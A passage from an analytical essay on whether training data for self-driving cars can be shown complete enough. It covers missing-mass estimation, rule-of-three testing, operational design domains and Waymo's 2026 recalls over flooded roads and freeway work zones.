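Research on open-set recognition deals with this problem. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), by Walter Scheirer and colleagues, formally defined it as recognition in which a system in use may encounter objects from classes unknown during training. An ordinary classifier gives every input one of its known labels, however far the input lies from any training example. The paper proposed penalising a classifier for applying known labels far from its training examples, so that it can reject an input as unknown.

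A pedestrian detector can also involve the closed-world assumption in its original form. If the braking software treats the road as empty whenever the detector outputs no bounding boxes, it is using a failure to find a person as proof that nobody is there. By Reiter's condition, this inference is sound only if the detector finds everyone who is present.

A trained network, however, differs from a closed-world database because it stores parameters rather than a list of facts, and it interpolates between its training examples. After training on people in red coats and blue coats, it will probably detect a person in a purple coat, even if no training image contained one. A closed-world database with no entry for purple coats would treat the claim that such a person exists as false. Counting the conditions missing from the training data can therefore greatly overstate how often the network will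 fail.

One advantage of the database over a network is that engineers know in advance how it will answer any query about a missing entry. If the database contains only simple facts, adding a flight changes only the answer about that flight. Engineers have to run a network to find out how it responds to a new input, and training it on new images can change its responses to familiar ones.

Results about logical lists therefore apply to learned systems only by analogy. Even some logicians came to doubt how much reasoning their methods could describe. McDermott (1987), who said he had helped develop the "logicist" position, rejected its premise that a lot of reasoning is deductive or nearly so.

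### Acting without a complete list

The logicians still allowed a robot to act before anyone had finished the list. Thielscher contrasts open environments with the closed one of Shakey, an early robot that pushed toy blocks around without having to allow for unexpected disturbances. In an open environment, he writes, a robot has to ignore many unlikely obstacles, or it could never make plans that are reasonable but not guaranteed to work. It is likewise reasonable to start a car without inspecting the tail pipe. This counts against inferring that nobody should use a system merely because nobody can prove its data complete.

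Ignoring the potato is reasonable partly because being wrong does little harm. The engine doesn't start, and the driver gets out to look. A self-driving car that treats the road as clear by default may hit someone before the mistake is detected. The logicians' programs also received each exception as a stated fact, such as that a block is glued to the table. A self-driving car has to detect exceptions itself, possibly with the same network whose training data lacked them. How well learned systems can detect novelty while driving is a separate, empirical question.

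Defaults can also be cautious. McCarthy considered a traveller who wants to catch a train from a station on the other side of the tracks. The possibility that a train is coming is reason enough to take the bridge instead of walking across the tracks. But the traveller shouldn't conclude that a train *is* coming, because that would mean being too late to catch it, and giving up. Antoniou similarly notes that a default, such as the presumption of innocence, can be right even if it is not the most probable conclusion, because a different decision could lead to disaster.

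A car could follow the same principle and brake for any solid object it can't identify, without deciding that the object is a person. But it would never move if it braked for every hazard that was merely possible. Developers have to choose which possibilities the car ignores and justify those choices in the safety case.

### How the argument differs from Hume's problem

The open-world argument can look like a new version of the problem of induction. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that no number of observations can prove that the future will resemble the past. Replying that it always has so far assumes what needs to be proved. Hume's argument applies to all empirical evidence, including crash tests, brake tests and the record of every human driver. If the open-world argument were only a version of Hume's, it would give no special reason to distrust training data.

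Unlike Hume's doubt about induction, the open-world argument works even if the future resembles the past. In both of Koopman's imagined worlds, each kind of surprise keeps the same frequency forever. Hume's doubt applies equally to both, but the open-world argument is much stronger in the one with the heavy tail. Its strength therefore depends on the environment, and it could be weak for a shuttle in a fenced yard. Some gaps in training data do arise because the world changes, as when electric scooters appeared on the streets, but recognizing this requires no general doubt about induction.

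Brakes also differ from neural networks in how well engineers can predict their failures. Engineers who test a brake know from physical theory which variables matter, such as temperature, load and wear, and roughly how braking depends on each, so they can extrapolate from a modest number of tests. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a street scene will cause a neural network to make mistakes. The difference is one of degree, because someone still has to judge that the theory of the brake applies. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, observed that scientists look for rules without exceptions, but that people still need common sense to decide whether a scientific model has left out anything important. If "proven" means certainty that nothing has been left out, conventional brakes don't meet that standard either.

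A weaker demand is that the missing conditions be improbable enough. McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace default reasoning, because they normally require a sample space, a list of all the possibilities, and he saw no fixed list. He added that people usually settle on the normal interpretation of the puzzle before they think of a sea monster, let alone give it a probability. This is a good objection to assigning a probability to each possible obstacle, but it has less force against estimating the missing mass, because estimating that total doesn't require anyone to think of the sea monster first.

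## Estimating the probability of conditions not yet seen

Engineers can estimate the missing mass without identifying any of the missing conditions. The Good–Turing estimate is *N*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of kinds of condition that appear exactly once in the data. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

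To see why this works, suppose one of the *n* observations is picked at random and hidden. It is new relative to the others if its kind appears nowhere else in the data. This is true of exactly *N*₁ observations, so the hidden one is new with probability *N*₁/*n*. The next observation should be new about as often.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give the algebra behind this. Suppose that the observations are independent and that some kind has probability *p*. All *n* observations miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summing over all kinds, the average missing mass is

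Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance that the kind appears exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the *n* observations could be the one. Summing again and dividing by *n* gives the average value of *N*₁/*n*:

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only in the exponent. On average, the estimate equals the missing mass of a dataset with one observation fewer, which differs from the average missing mass of the full dataset by at most 1/*n*. We can calculate the estimate without listing the kinds or knowing how many there are.

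The estimate differs between Koopman's two imagined worlds, in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles but the surprises come in either 100 kinds or 100,000. If each mile counts as one observation, then after a billion miles in the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of them will have turned up exactly once. The estimate is therefore 990 in a billion, or one new kind of surprise every 1.01 million miles. The true figure is the same, since about 99,000 kinds remain and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. In the world with 100 kinds, almost every kind will have turned up several times. The average number seen exactly once is 0.045, which gives an average estimate of about 5 in 100 billion per mile and also matches the true average.

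### How far off the estimate can be

Those figures are averages over many imagined tests. In a single test with 100,000 kinds, the number seen once will usually be within a few dozen of 990, so the typical error is about 3%. With 100 kinds, the number seen once is zero in about 95 tests out of 100, which makes the estimate zero too. An estimate of zero is nearly always right, because the chance that any kind remains unseen is below half a percent. But if one does remain, the estimate will probably still be zero.

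McAllester and Schapire (2000) proved the first confidence bounds on the missing mass that hold for any distribution. They limit the absolute error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the Good–Turing estimate to study false statements by language models, restates a related bound from later work. The probability that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²*n*). For the earlier example's two million recorded encounters with pedestrians, ε is about 0.0012 at 95% confidence. The team wanted to know whether the missing mass was below one in 10,000, and this margin alone is about twelve times that. Shrinking it to one in 10,000 would take 300 million encounters.

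Such guarantees are loose because they must cover the worst case. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*, or a typical error of about 0.78/√*n*. After a billion miles, that is 25 times the true rate of new surprises in the world with 100,000 kinds, where the actual error is about 3% of that rate. The worst cases are distributions in which a large share of the probability mass is still missing, which is clearly not the case after a billion mostly uneventful miles.

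Safety engineers often care about relative error, since it matters whether new conditions appear every million miles or every ten million. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. For any estimator, there is a distribution on which its relative error exceeds a fixed percentage, with more than a fixed probability, at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

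The proof uses kinds that come in pairs, with each pair half as probable as the one before. One kind in each pair has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, but the statistician doesn't know which is which. Suppose the data contain every kind up to the first member of some pair and nothing after it. The missing mass is then 1.25 times the pair's probability if the second member is the rarer one (0.25 for that member plus 1 for all later pairs together), and 1.75 times if it is the more common one. Both distributions can produce the same data, so any estimator must give the same estimate for both, although the true values are in the ratio 7 to 5.

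The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that estimates are bad in practice. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that an error of one hundredth of a percent is unavoidable with a probability of one in 10,000, though they did not seriously try to find larger values. Their proof also uses a distribution with a light tail, in which probabilities fall so fast that few kinds appear exactly once. With heavy tails that roughly follow a power law, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks to zero as data accumulate. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) shows that no other estimator improves substantially faster for such tails.

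When the tail is heavy, developers can count surprises easily even though they are hard to remove. In the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, developers couldn't fix their car with a billion test miles, but they could learn from those miles that it still needs work.

### Predicting how many new kinds will turn up

Developers deciding whether to keep collecting data also want to know how many new kinds they would find. The naturalist Corbet faced the same question in the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) retells the story and gives the formula that Good and Toulmin later found. The formula alternately adds and subtracts the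 counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

The formula also works for the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise. After a billion miles, about 990 kinds have appeared once and 5 have appeared twice, so it correctly predicts about 985 new kinds in the next billion miles. It works less well with 100 kinds, most of which have appeared around ten times. The alternating sum is then mostly noise and can easily be ten or minus ten, even though there is almost nothing left to find.

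The formula breaks down once the data more than doubles, because it multiplies the later counts by rapidly growing powers. Orlitsky and his co-authors found a way to damp these terms and proved that no method can predict further ahead than a multiple of the existing sample that grows only with log *n*. If the new sample is *t* times as large as the old one, their method's average squared error is at most about *n*^(−1/*t*), as a fraction of the square of the largest possible number of new kinds.

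A billion test miles with a thousand surprises give a sample of only a thousand, because the uneventful miles contain no new kinds of surprise. Leaving constants aside, if developers accept a typical error of 10% of the maximum, they can predict ahead about one and a half times the distance they have driven. Predicting ahead three times the distance driven would take a million surprises, which at the same rate means a trillion test miles. Predicting over the whole life of a large fleet therefore requires assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution.

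### Finite and infinite stocks of faults

In another approach, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, two British specialists in software reliability, derived a bound in 1996 on the risk that would remain if the number of faults were known. In their model, a program starts with *N* faults, each of which causes failures at its own constant rate. Testers run the program for a time *t* under realistic conditions and perfectly repair every fault that causes a failure.

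A fault with failure rate λ survives the test with probability e^(−λ*t*), so it contributes λe^(−λ*t*) on average to the remaining failure rate. This contribution is small for very frequent faults, which testers almost certainly find, and for very rare faults, which seldom cause failures. It is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e·*t*), so all *N* faults together contribute at most *N*/(e·*t*) on average.

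With 100 kinds of surprise and a billion test miles, the bound guarantees an average of at least 27 million miles between surprises. With 100,000 kinds, it guarantees only 27,000 miles, which is useless because the car already averaged a million miles between surprises before the test. The bound becomes informative with more driving. After about 74 billion test miles, it guarantees two million miles between surprises, though 69 billion test miles would actually be enough.

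Doubling the test halves the bound for a finite stock, whatever the individual failure rates are, but the bound is infinite for an infinite stock. The missing mass still shrinks towards zero as the data grow, because the probabilities of all the kinds add up to one, but the decline can be arbitrarily slow. If the *k*th most common condition has a probability proportional to *k*^(−10/9), the missing mass falls in proportion to *n*^(−0.1), and halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

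This weakens the role of the first premise in the open-world argument. If there are infinitely many conditions, a large enough dataset will still bring the missing mass below any chosen threshold, but there is no longer a general bound on how large that dataset must be.

Developers also cannot determine *N* from their data. After a billion miles, they could hardly tell whether there were ten million kinds of surprise or infinitely many, because in either case probably none would have appeared twice. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that statisticians who estimate the total number of kinds have to assume a minimum probability for each. Developers of conventional software can at least get a plausible *N* from experience with similar programs, but it is hard to see where such a number would come from for streets.

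### What a clean record shows

The rule of three applies when something has not happened. If a failure has probability *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. So after *n* miles without failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n* per mile.

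The team in the pedestrian example used this rule when it recorded another 30,000 encounters. It needed far fewer than the 300 million in the general bound because it finalized its catalogue before testing it on fresh data.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to road deaths. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance of doing so. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O’Kelly, Sinha and colleagues quote the study's wider conclusion that the distance needed ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The higher figures apply to harder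 tests, such as showing that the car is safer than human drivers by a given margin.

A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, so in 2016 it seemed that nobody could prove a car safe by driving it. A commercial fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need less than two years. The problem now is more that a company can collect the evidence only after it has put the cars on the road. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever new software changes how they drive.

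Koopman offered a similar rule in his 2018 talk. If the target is one critical mishap per 100 million miles, developers should test for three to ten times that distance, up to a billion miles, and see fewer than ten critical mishaps. He put a billion miles at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The limit on mishaps is a little weak, because a car that only just meets the target would average ten in a billion miles. For 95% confidence that the car does better than the target, developers could allow no more than four.

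A test record without failures is also weak evidence when the tests rarely include dangerous cases. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, warns that "we did not observe failures in this sample" can mislead for this reason. It recommends importance sampling, as do O'Kelly and colleagues. This method simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur, then gives each result proportionally less weight. In O'Kelly and colleagues' experiments, which simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of a California interstate, importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation.

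Their method needs a probability distribution for traffic, which they learned from recordings. DNV likewise says its guarantee holds only if the simulator is realistic and the distribution of operating conditions is right. Importance sampling cuts the number of simulations needed to measure the risk from conditions that engineers have modelled, but it does not reduce the missing mass.

### Estimates from driving data

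Several groups have tried to measure how complete their recordings of real traffic are. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) started with a catalogue of scenario types, such as lane changes and emergency braking, and the frequency of each. They added one hypothetical unseen type, gave it a probability, and simulated how many recorded scenarios it would take to include every type at least once. Under their method, a developer who has recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type can stop collecting.

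Three of their four catalogues were fictional, and the fourth had six types based on American driving data. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to real traffic. They used highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways, and trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes into categories. They did this three times and got 64, 128 and 253 categories. Each entry in the table is the number of scenarios needed for 95% certainty, and the columns give the probability of the hypothetical unseen type.

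| | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Hauer and colleagues, highway, 15 types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer and colleagues, city, 30 types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 64 categories | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 128 categories | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 253 categories | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

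When the hypothetical type is by far the rarest, the simulations mostly reproduce the rule of three, because all the other types have appeared by the time it does. The highway figure of 332,544 is 11% higher than the rule predicts, and nothing in the model explains the difference. When some known types are rarer than the hypothetical one, they determine how many scenarios are needed. The city catalogue needs 46,007 scenarios in the first column because half of its types have probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 2,000.

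Roßberg and his co-authors write that their results contradict the earlier finding that the number of categories doesn't matter. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the number also makes almost no difference in the last column of their results. More categories require more data when some of the new ones are very rare. Their figures are approximate, because they ran 100,000 simulations where the formula called for trillions.

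The number of categories still greatly affects whether the data counts as sufficient. By the standard of one in 1,000, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough with 64 categories but only a third of what is needed with 128, even though the road and the recordings are the same. The frequencies also don't describe ordinary motorway traffic, because the researchers balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common.

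The stopping rule's guarantee is also weaker than it seems. In their worked example, Hauer and his co-authors have 50,000 scenarios of 45 types and conclude with 99% confidence that no unseen type has a probability of one in 10,000 or more. That conclusion holds if there is only one candidate type. If there are a hundred, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the odds are about even that at least one is missing from the 50,000 scenarios. The rule also puts no limit on the combined probability of many rarer types, which is what matters in a heavy tail. Developers would learn more by freezing the catalogue of types first and then checking it against new recordings. If none of the next 50,000 scenarios is of a new type, the rule of three limits the combined probability of all unseen types to about 6 in 100,000.

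de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, studied variation within one familiar activity. From 60 hours of driving by 20 people, they extracted about 2,800 cases of braking and described each by its average deceleration, the drop in speed and the final speed. They then estimated how far the distribution in their data was likely to be from the true one. If deceleration is independent of the two speeds, about 800 cases bring the error below a threshold of 0.003. If it isn't, they would need about 28,000, ten times as many as they had. They suggest a threshold of about 0.001 for analysing edge cases. Extending their curve that far gives something like ten million cases without the independence assumption, though a curve based on 2,800 cases can't support much weight at that distance.

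All this concerns ordinary braking. De Gelder and colleagues recognised that detecting whether whole classes of scenario are missing is an unseen-species problem, and left it for later work. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reports that more than 200,000 scenarios from highD can reach 100% coverage under certain conditions. But coverage there means that the scenarios represent the contents of the recordings and the stated operating domain. The paper also leaves the completeness of the recordings to future research.

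*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows how much a dataset's measured coverage can depend on whether classes are simply counted or weighted by probability. It sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes defined by combinations of features. Using all the features, the drives covered only 26% of the classes and left 3,702 without an example. When the classification used four features, four of the sixteen possible combinations accounted for 95% of the segments. Whether the 3,702 empty classes matter depends on how often they occur and how severe the consequences would be.

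### What counts as the same condition

All of these estimates depend on someone deciding when two observations are of the same kind. If each photograph counts as its own kind, *N*₁ equals *n* and the Good–Turing estimate is 1. This means the next photograph is certain to be new, which is true but useless. If all photographs count as "street scenes", the estimate is zero.

Between these extremes, the right grouping depends on how the network generalizes. If engineers count the 100,000 kinds of surprise as 100 families of 1,000, the estimate after a billion miles will be close to zero. That is correct if training on one member of a family fixes the rest. Otherwise the car is hardly any safer, because the engineers have grouped problems that the network must learn separately.

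Software testing avoids much of this difficulty. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery*, which treats the behaviours of a program as species and each test input as a catch. A testing tool can feed a program millions of random inputs and record which parts of the code each one reaches. Testers can use that record to decide whether two inputs count as the same, at least as far as the code is concerned. There is no such record for conditions on a street, and recording which code a neural network runs would help little, because the network performs much the same calculations whether or not it detects a pedestrian.

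Errors in the data further complicate the estimate, because an error that occurs once looks like a rare condition. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) fitted a curve to the rate at which new scenarios filled the range of possible values, and estimated the coverage of inD, a public traffic dataset, at 81.52%. On a private collection of about 1.6 million trajectories, the fit did not converge, because scattered recording errors kept appearing as new scenarios. Such errors make a dataset seem less complete than it is.

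### Independence, change and unnoticed surprises

Clustered observations have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. A camera that records 25 images a second will capture the same umbrella 75 times in three seconds. If each image counts as an observation, almost no kind appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate falls to nearly zero however much is missing. Counting encounters instead of images solves this, but encounters can also cluster across a fleet, as on Halloween, when many cars meet the same unusual sights. If every surprise in the world with 100,000 kinds happened to two cars at once, no kind would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero even though new surprises would still occur. Developers can reduce the error by treating each day, storm or neighbourhood as a single observation, but that leaves them with far fewer observations.

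The estimate also holds only if the next mile resembles the miles in the data. Hauer and colleagues warn that more recordings from the flatlands are unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. A fleet that moves to a new city needs a new estimate, and even in one city the estimate goes out of date. Developers can check for change by re-estimating the missing mass every month on fresh data. A sudden rise in new kinds of conditions would show that the old estimate no longer applies, but the cars would already be meeting those conditions.

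Finally, somebody has to notice that a condition is new. If a detector fails to find a person at the kerb and nothing happens, no one may ever record the encounter. Suppose the developers in the world with 100,000 kinds notice only one surprise in ten. After a billion miles they have recorded about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, so they estimate one new surprise per ten million miles. The true rate is about ten times higher. The error is worst if engineers use the detector's own output to find the encounters, because the people it misses are never counted. To find out how many surprises go unrecorded, developers would need people to check a random sample of the footage, including the hours in which the car reported nothing unusual.

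## The reply that a restricted operating domain makes the world finite

Developers have some control over what a car will meet, because they choose where and when it drives. One reply to the open-world argument is that training data therefore need to cover only the operational design domain (ODD), since the safety case doesn't cover driving outside it. If the ODD is narrow enough, developers may be able to list every condition inside it and show that the data cover the list.

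A restriction can also remove dangers that nobody has identified. In Koopman's imagined world, there are 100,000 kinds of unsafe surprise, and a car meets one surprise per million miles. If 90% of the surprises happen in snow or heavy rain, which account for 10% of the miles, a company that stops driving in such weather will go nine million miles between surprises. To get the same improvement by finding and fixing surprises one at a time, it would have to drive about 220 billion test miles. The company needs to know only that the surprises cluster in bad weather, not what they look like, and the thousand or so surprises in a billion test miles would make the clustering obvious.

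### Systems with a few bounded inputs

The reply works best for a component with few enough possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a controller with no memory reads three sensors, each of which can return 1,024 different values. There are about 1.07 billion possible combinations of readings. A computer that runs a million tests a second can try them all in 18 minutes, after which it no longer matters how complete the training data were. A camera has far too many possible inputs for this. The number of possible grey images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits.

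A proof can cover the whole range of an input that varies continuously, even though nobody can test every value. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved properties of neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original system looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

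Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Fixing which of these two cases applies to each unit makes the whole network a linear function, and standard methods can then determine whether any input in a given range leads to forbidden advice. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to do this, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the solver fixes a unit's case only when it has to and rules out huge groups of cases at once. Katz and his co-authors proved, for example, that the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching. For some other requirements, the solver either found violating inputs or ran out of time.

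This success comes from having few, bounded inputs and requirements that engineers can state as conditions on those inputs, not from making the world finite. Five continuous quantities can combine in infinitely many ways, and any training set contains only finitely many of those combinations, so the first two premises of the open-world argument still hold. The third premise fails because engineers *can* give a guarantee for conditions absent from the data. They can express "the other aircraft is straight ahead" as a range of angles, but they can't express "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a range of pixel values. Network size is another obstacle, because Katz and colleagues showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow.

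The guarantee also covers only what the network does with its inputs. If a sensor measures the wrong distance or fails to detect a balloon, the network may give advice that is correct for those inputs but not for the actual situation.

### Fenced sites, simulated roads and aircraft

Physical barriers can partly close an environment that is too complex to describe in a few numbers. Mining companies run driverless haul trucks in zones that the public can't enter, and staffed vehicles there carry equipment that reports their positions, so the trucks don't have to recognize them by sight. The site's owner decides what may enter, just as an airline decides which flights it runs, so the closed-world assumption is more reasonable there than on a public street. But controlling entry doesn't guarantee safety. In 2014 a driverless truck collided with a staffed water cart, an ordinary vehicle for such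 a site, at an iron-ore mine in Western Australia.

A simulator offers still more control. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents a full safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulated car. A radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not. The ODD is a straight rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and one pedestrian at a time. Following the AMLAS guidance, the team wrote separate requirements for data completeness, including the range of pedestrians and their distances from the car. They could then write scripts to generate any images needed to meet those requirements.

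Even so, the requirements specify a *sufficient* range of examples, and someone has to judge what is sufficient. The team also added a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data, since the radar might detect a non-pedestrian object that the first network had never been trained on. So the developers still planned for gaps in their list, even though their system had one of the smallest road domains anyone has described and they controlled all of it.

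In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses this relative notion of completeness. EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD for the intended application, where the applicant's own data quality requirements define "sufficiently". It treats representativeness as a separate property, which concerns whether the data have a similar distribution to the inputs the system will receive in use. It also asks that systems monitor whether their inputs stay within the ODD.

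The word "sufficiently" makes the requirement closer to list completeness or probabilistic completeness, depending on what the applicant specifies, than to the exhaustive completeness that "entire space" suggests. An applicant can therefore meet the requirement and an auditor can check it. For a landing aid that has to find a runway in a camera image, the list might contain the approach angle, distance, time of day, visibility and runway markings. Air traffic control and airport fences keep many other things away from the runway, while a city street has no equivalent of either.

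### What an ODD leaves open

The usual description of an ODD has three main parts, which ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, calls scenery (such as road and junction types), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A developer can use these terms to limit a car to freeways, by day, in dry weather, below 65 miles per hour. The car would then avoid traffic lights and nearly all pedestrians, but could still encounter a mattress that falls off a truck, because none of these limits restricts what other vehicles carry.

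Developers could add "no debris on the road" to the operational design domain (ODD), but the vehicle could still encounter debris, just as it could encounter a cyclist on a motorway despite the rule against cycling there.

Each attribute also covers many different situations. A "yes" for "work zone" includes a lane that has been behind concrete barriers for a year, a row of cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago, the same cones after a truck has knocked three of them over, and a closed ramp with a sign but no workers in sight. A dataset with thousands of work zones will satisfy this entry but may contain none of the last kind.

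A restriction also has to be enforced, and partial failures to enforce it can remove much of its benefit. Suppose the company in the earlier example still drives a tenth of the miles in snow and heavy rain that it meant to avoid. Its cars then go 4.8 million miles between surprises instead of nine million.

A company can enforce a restriction before the trip, using maps, forecasts and notices of closures. Otherwise the car has to recognize on the road that it is about to leave its domain and then do something safe, such as pulling over. The open-world argument then also applies to recognizing the boundary, because a network that recognizes work zones needs training data on work zones, and nobody can list every work zone in advance.

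Recognizing a condition may still be easier than coping with it. To stay out of a work zone, a car only has to detect that something is wrong, not find a route between the excavators. Many false alarms are acceptable if stopping is safe. But stopping in a live freeway lane is itself dangerous, so developers have to make the detector less sensitive and accept that it will miss some closures.

### Flooded roads

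In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly changed its operating domain after its cars had entered places they should not have. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

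The car had therefore detected possible deep water, but its software slowed the car instead of stopping it. Monitoring the edge of a domain only helps if the system responds correctly to what the monitor detects.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation for all 3,791 recalled vehicles. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The cars didn't have to recognize water any better, because the restrictions relied on information the company had before the cars reached the road. The report describes the restrictions as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development.

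A month later, a Waymo car stopped in flood water in Atlanta and the company paused its service there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). SFist (2026) wrote that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of the extreme weather. The April restriction applied only to faster roads, and neither article gives the speed limit of the flooded road, so it is unclear whether the controls failed to keep the car off a restricted road or Waymo had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Suspending service in a whole city avoids both problems, but it also stops cars from using streets that are dry.

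Changing the domain after a failure also makes the claim of completeness harder to test. Before 20 April, the approved scope included driving on faster roads at risk of flooding, and afterwards it excluded some of that driving. This was a sensible precaution, but a developer who redraws the domain whenever a car fails can keep claiming that the data cover the domain. The claim can be tested only if the developer states the boundary in advance and counts every failure inside it and every time a car crosses it.

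### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway work zones proved harder to exclude. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered them. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned work zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the report, the cars failed to recognize the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

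CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car sped up in a work zone in May, despite construction signs and lights, while police followed it.

Such entries are rare relative to the number of work zones the cars pass. Waymo put that number at more than 10,000 a day in the statement SFist quoted. At that rate, the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May would include at least 380,000 encounters, or about 29,000 for each of the 13 entries. The rate of entries on freeways must have been higher, perhaps much higher, because Waymo's figure isn't limited to freeways and freeway driving was restricted for part of that time. The entries also came in clusters, probably because several cars met the same closure before anyone could intervene.

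After the May entries, Waymo stopped all driverless freeway service. Between 16 and 29 June, it installed new software that recognizes freeway work zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car down when it may be in one. It also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned work zones and to give remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public rides returned starting in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

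This remedy combined the two ways of enforcing a restriction. Waymo used advance information to avoid planned closures and relied on the cars' perception for the rest.

It was not enough. The next recall, 26E086, followed eight incidents involving Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A Reuters report, published in French by Boursorama as *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, adds that the last three, all in lanes coned off for roadworks, came three days after Waymo had again changed its approved scope, this time to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

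There were 13 entries into closed lanes in the 38 days before the June remedy and 11 in the 40 days after it. These counts are not enough to judge the remedy without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, which Waymo has not published in its recall reports. The software may have lowered the rate per mile while the number of miles rose. The fleet had grown from 3,871 recalled vehicles to 4,488, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that the company had expanded its service area in California in August. The change of scope on 6 November is also hard to judge from three days, particularly as its stated aim was only to reduce exposure, not eliminate it. The incidents show that neither measure reliably kept the cars out of closed lanes.

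### California's ban and the national withdrawal

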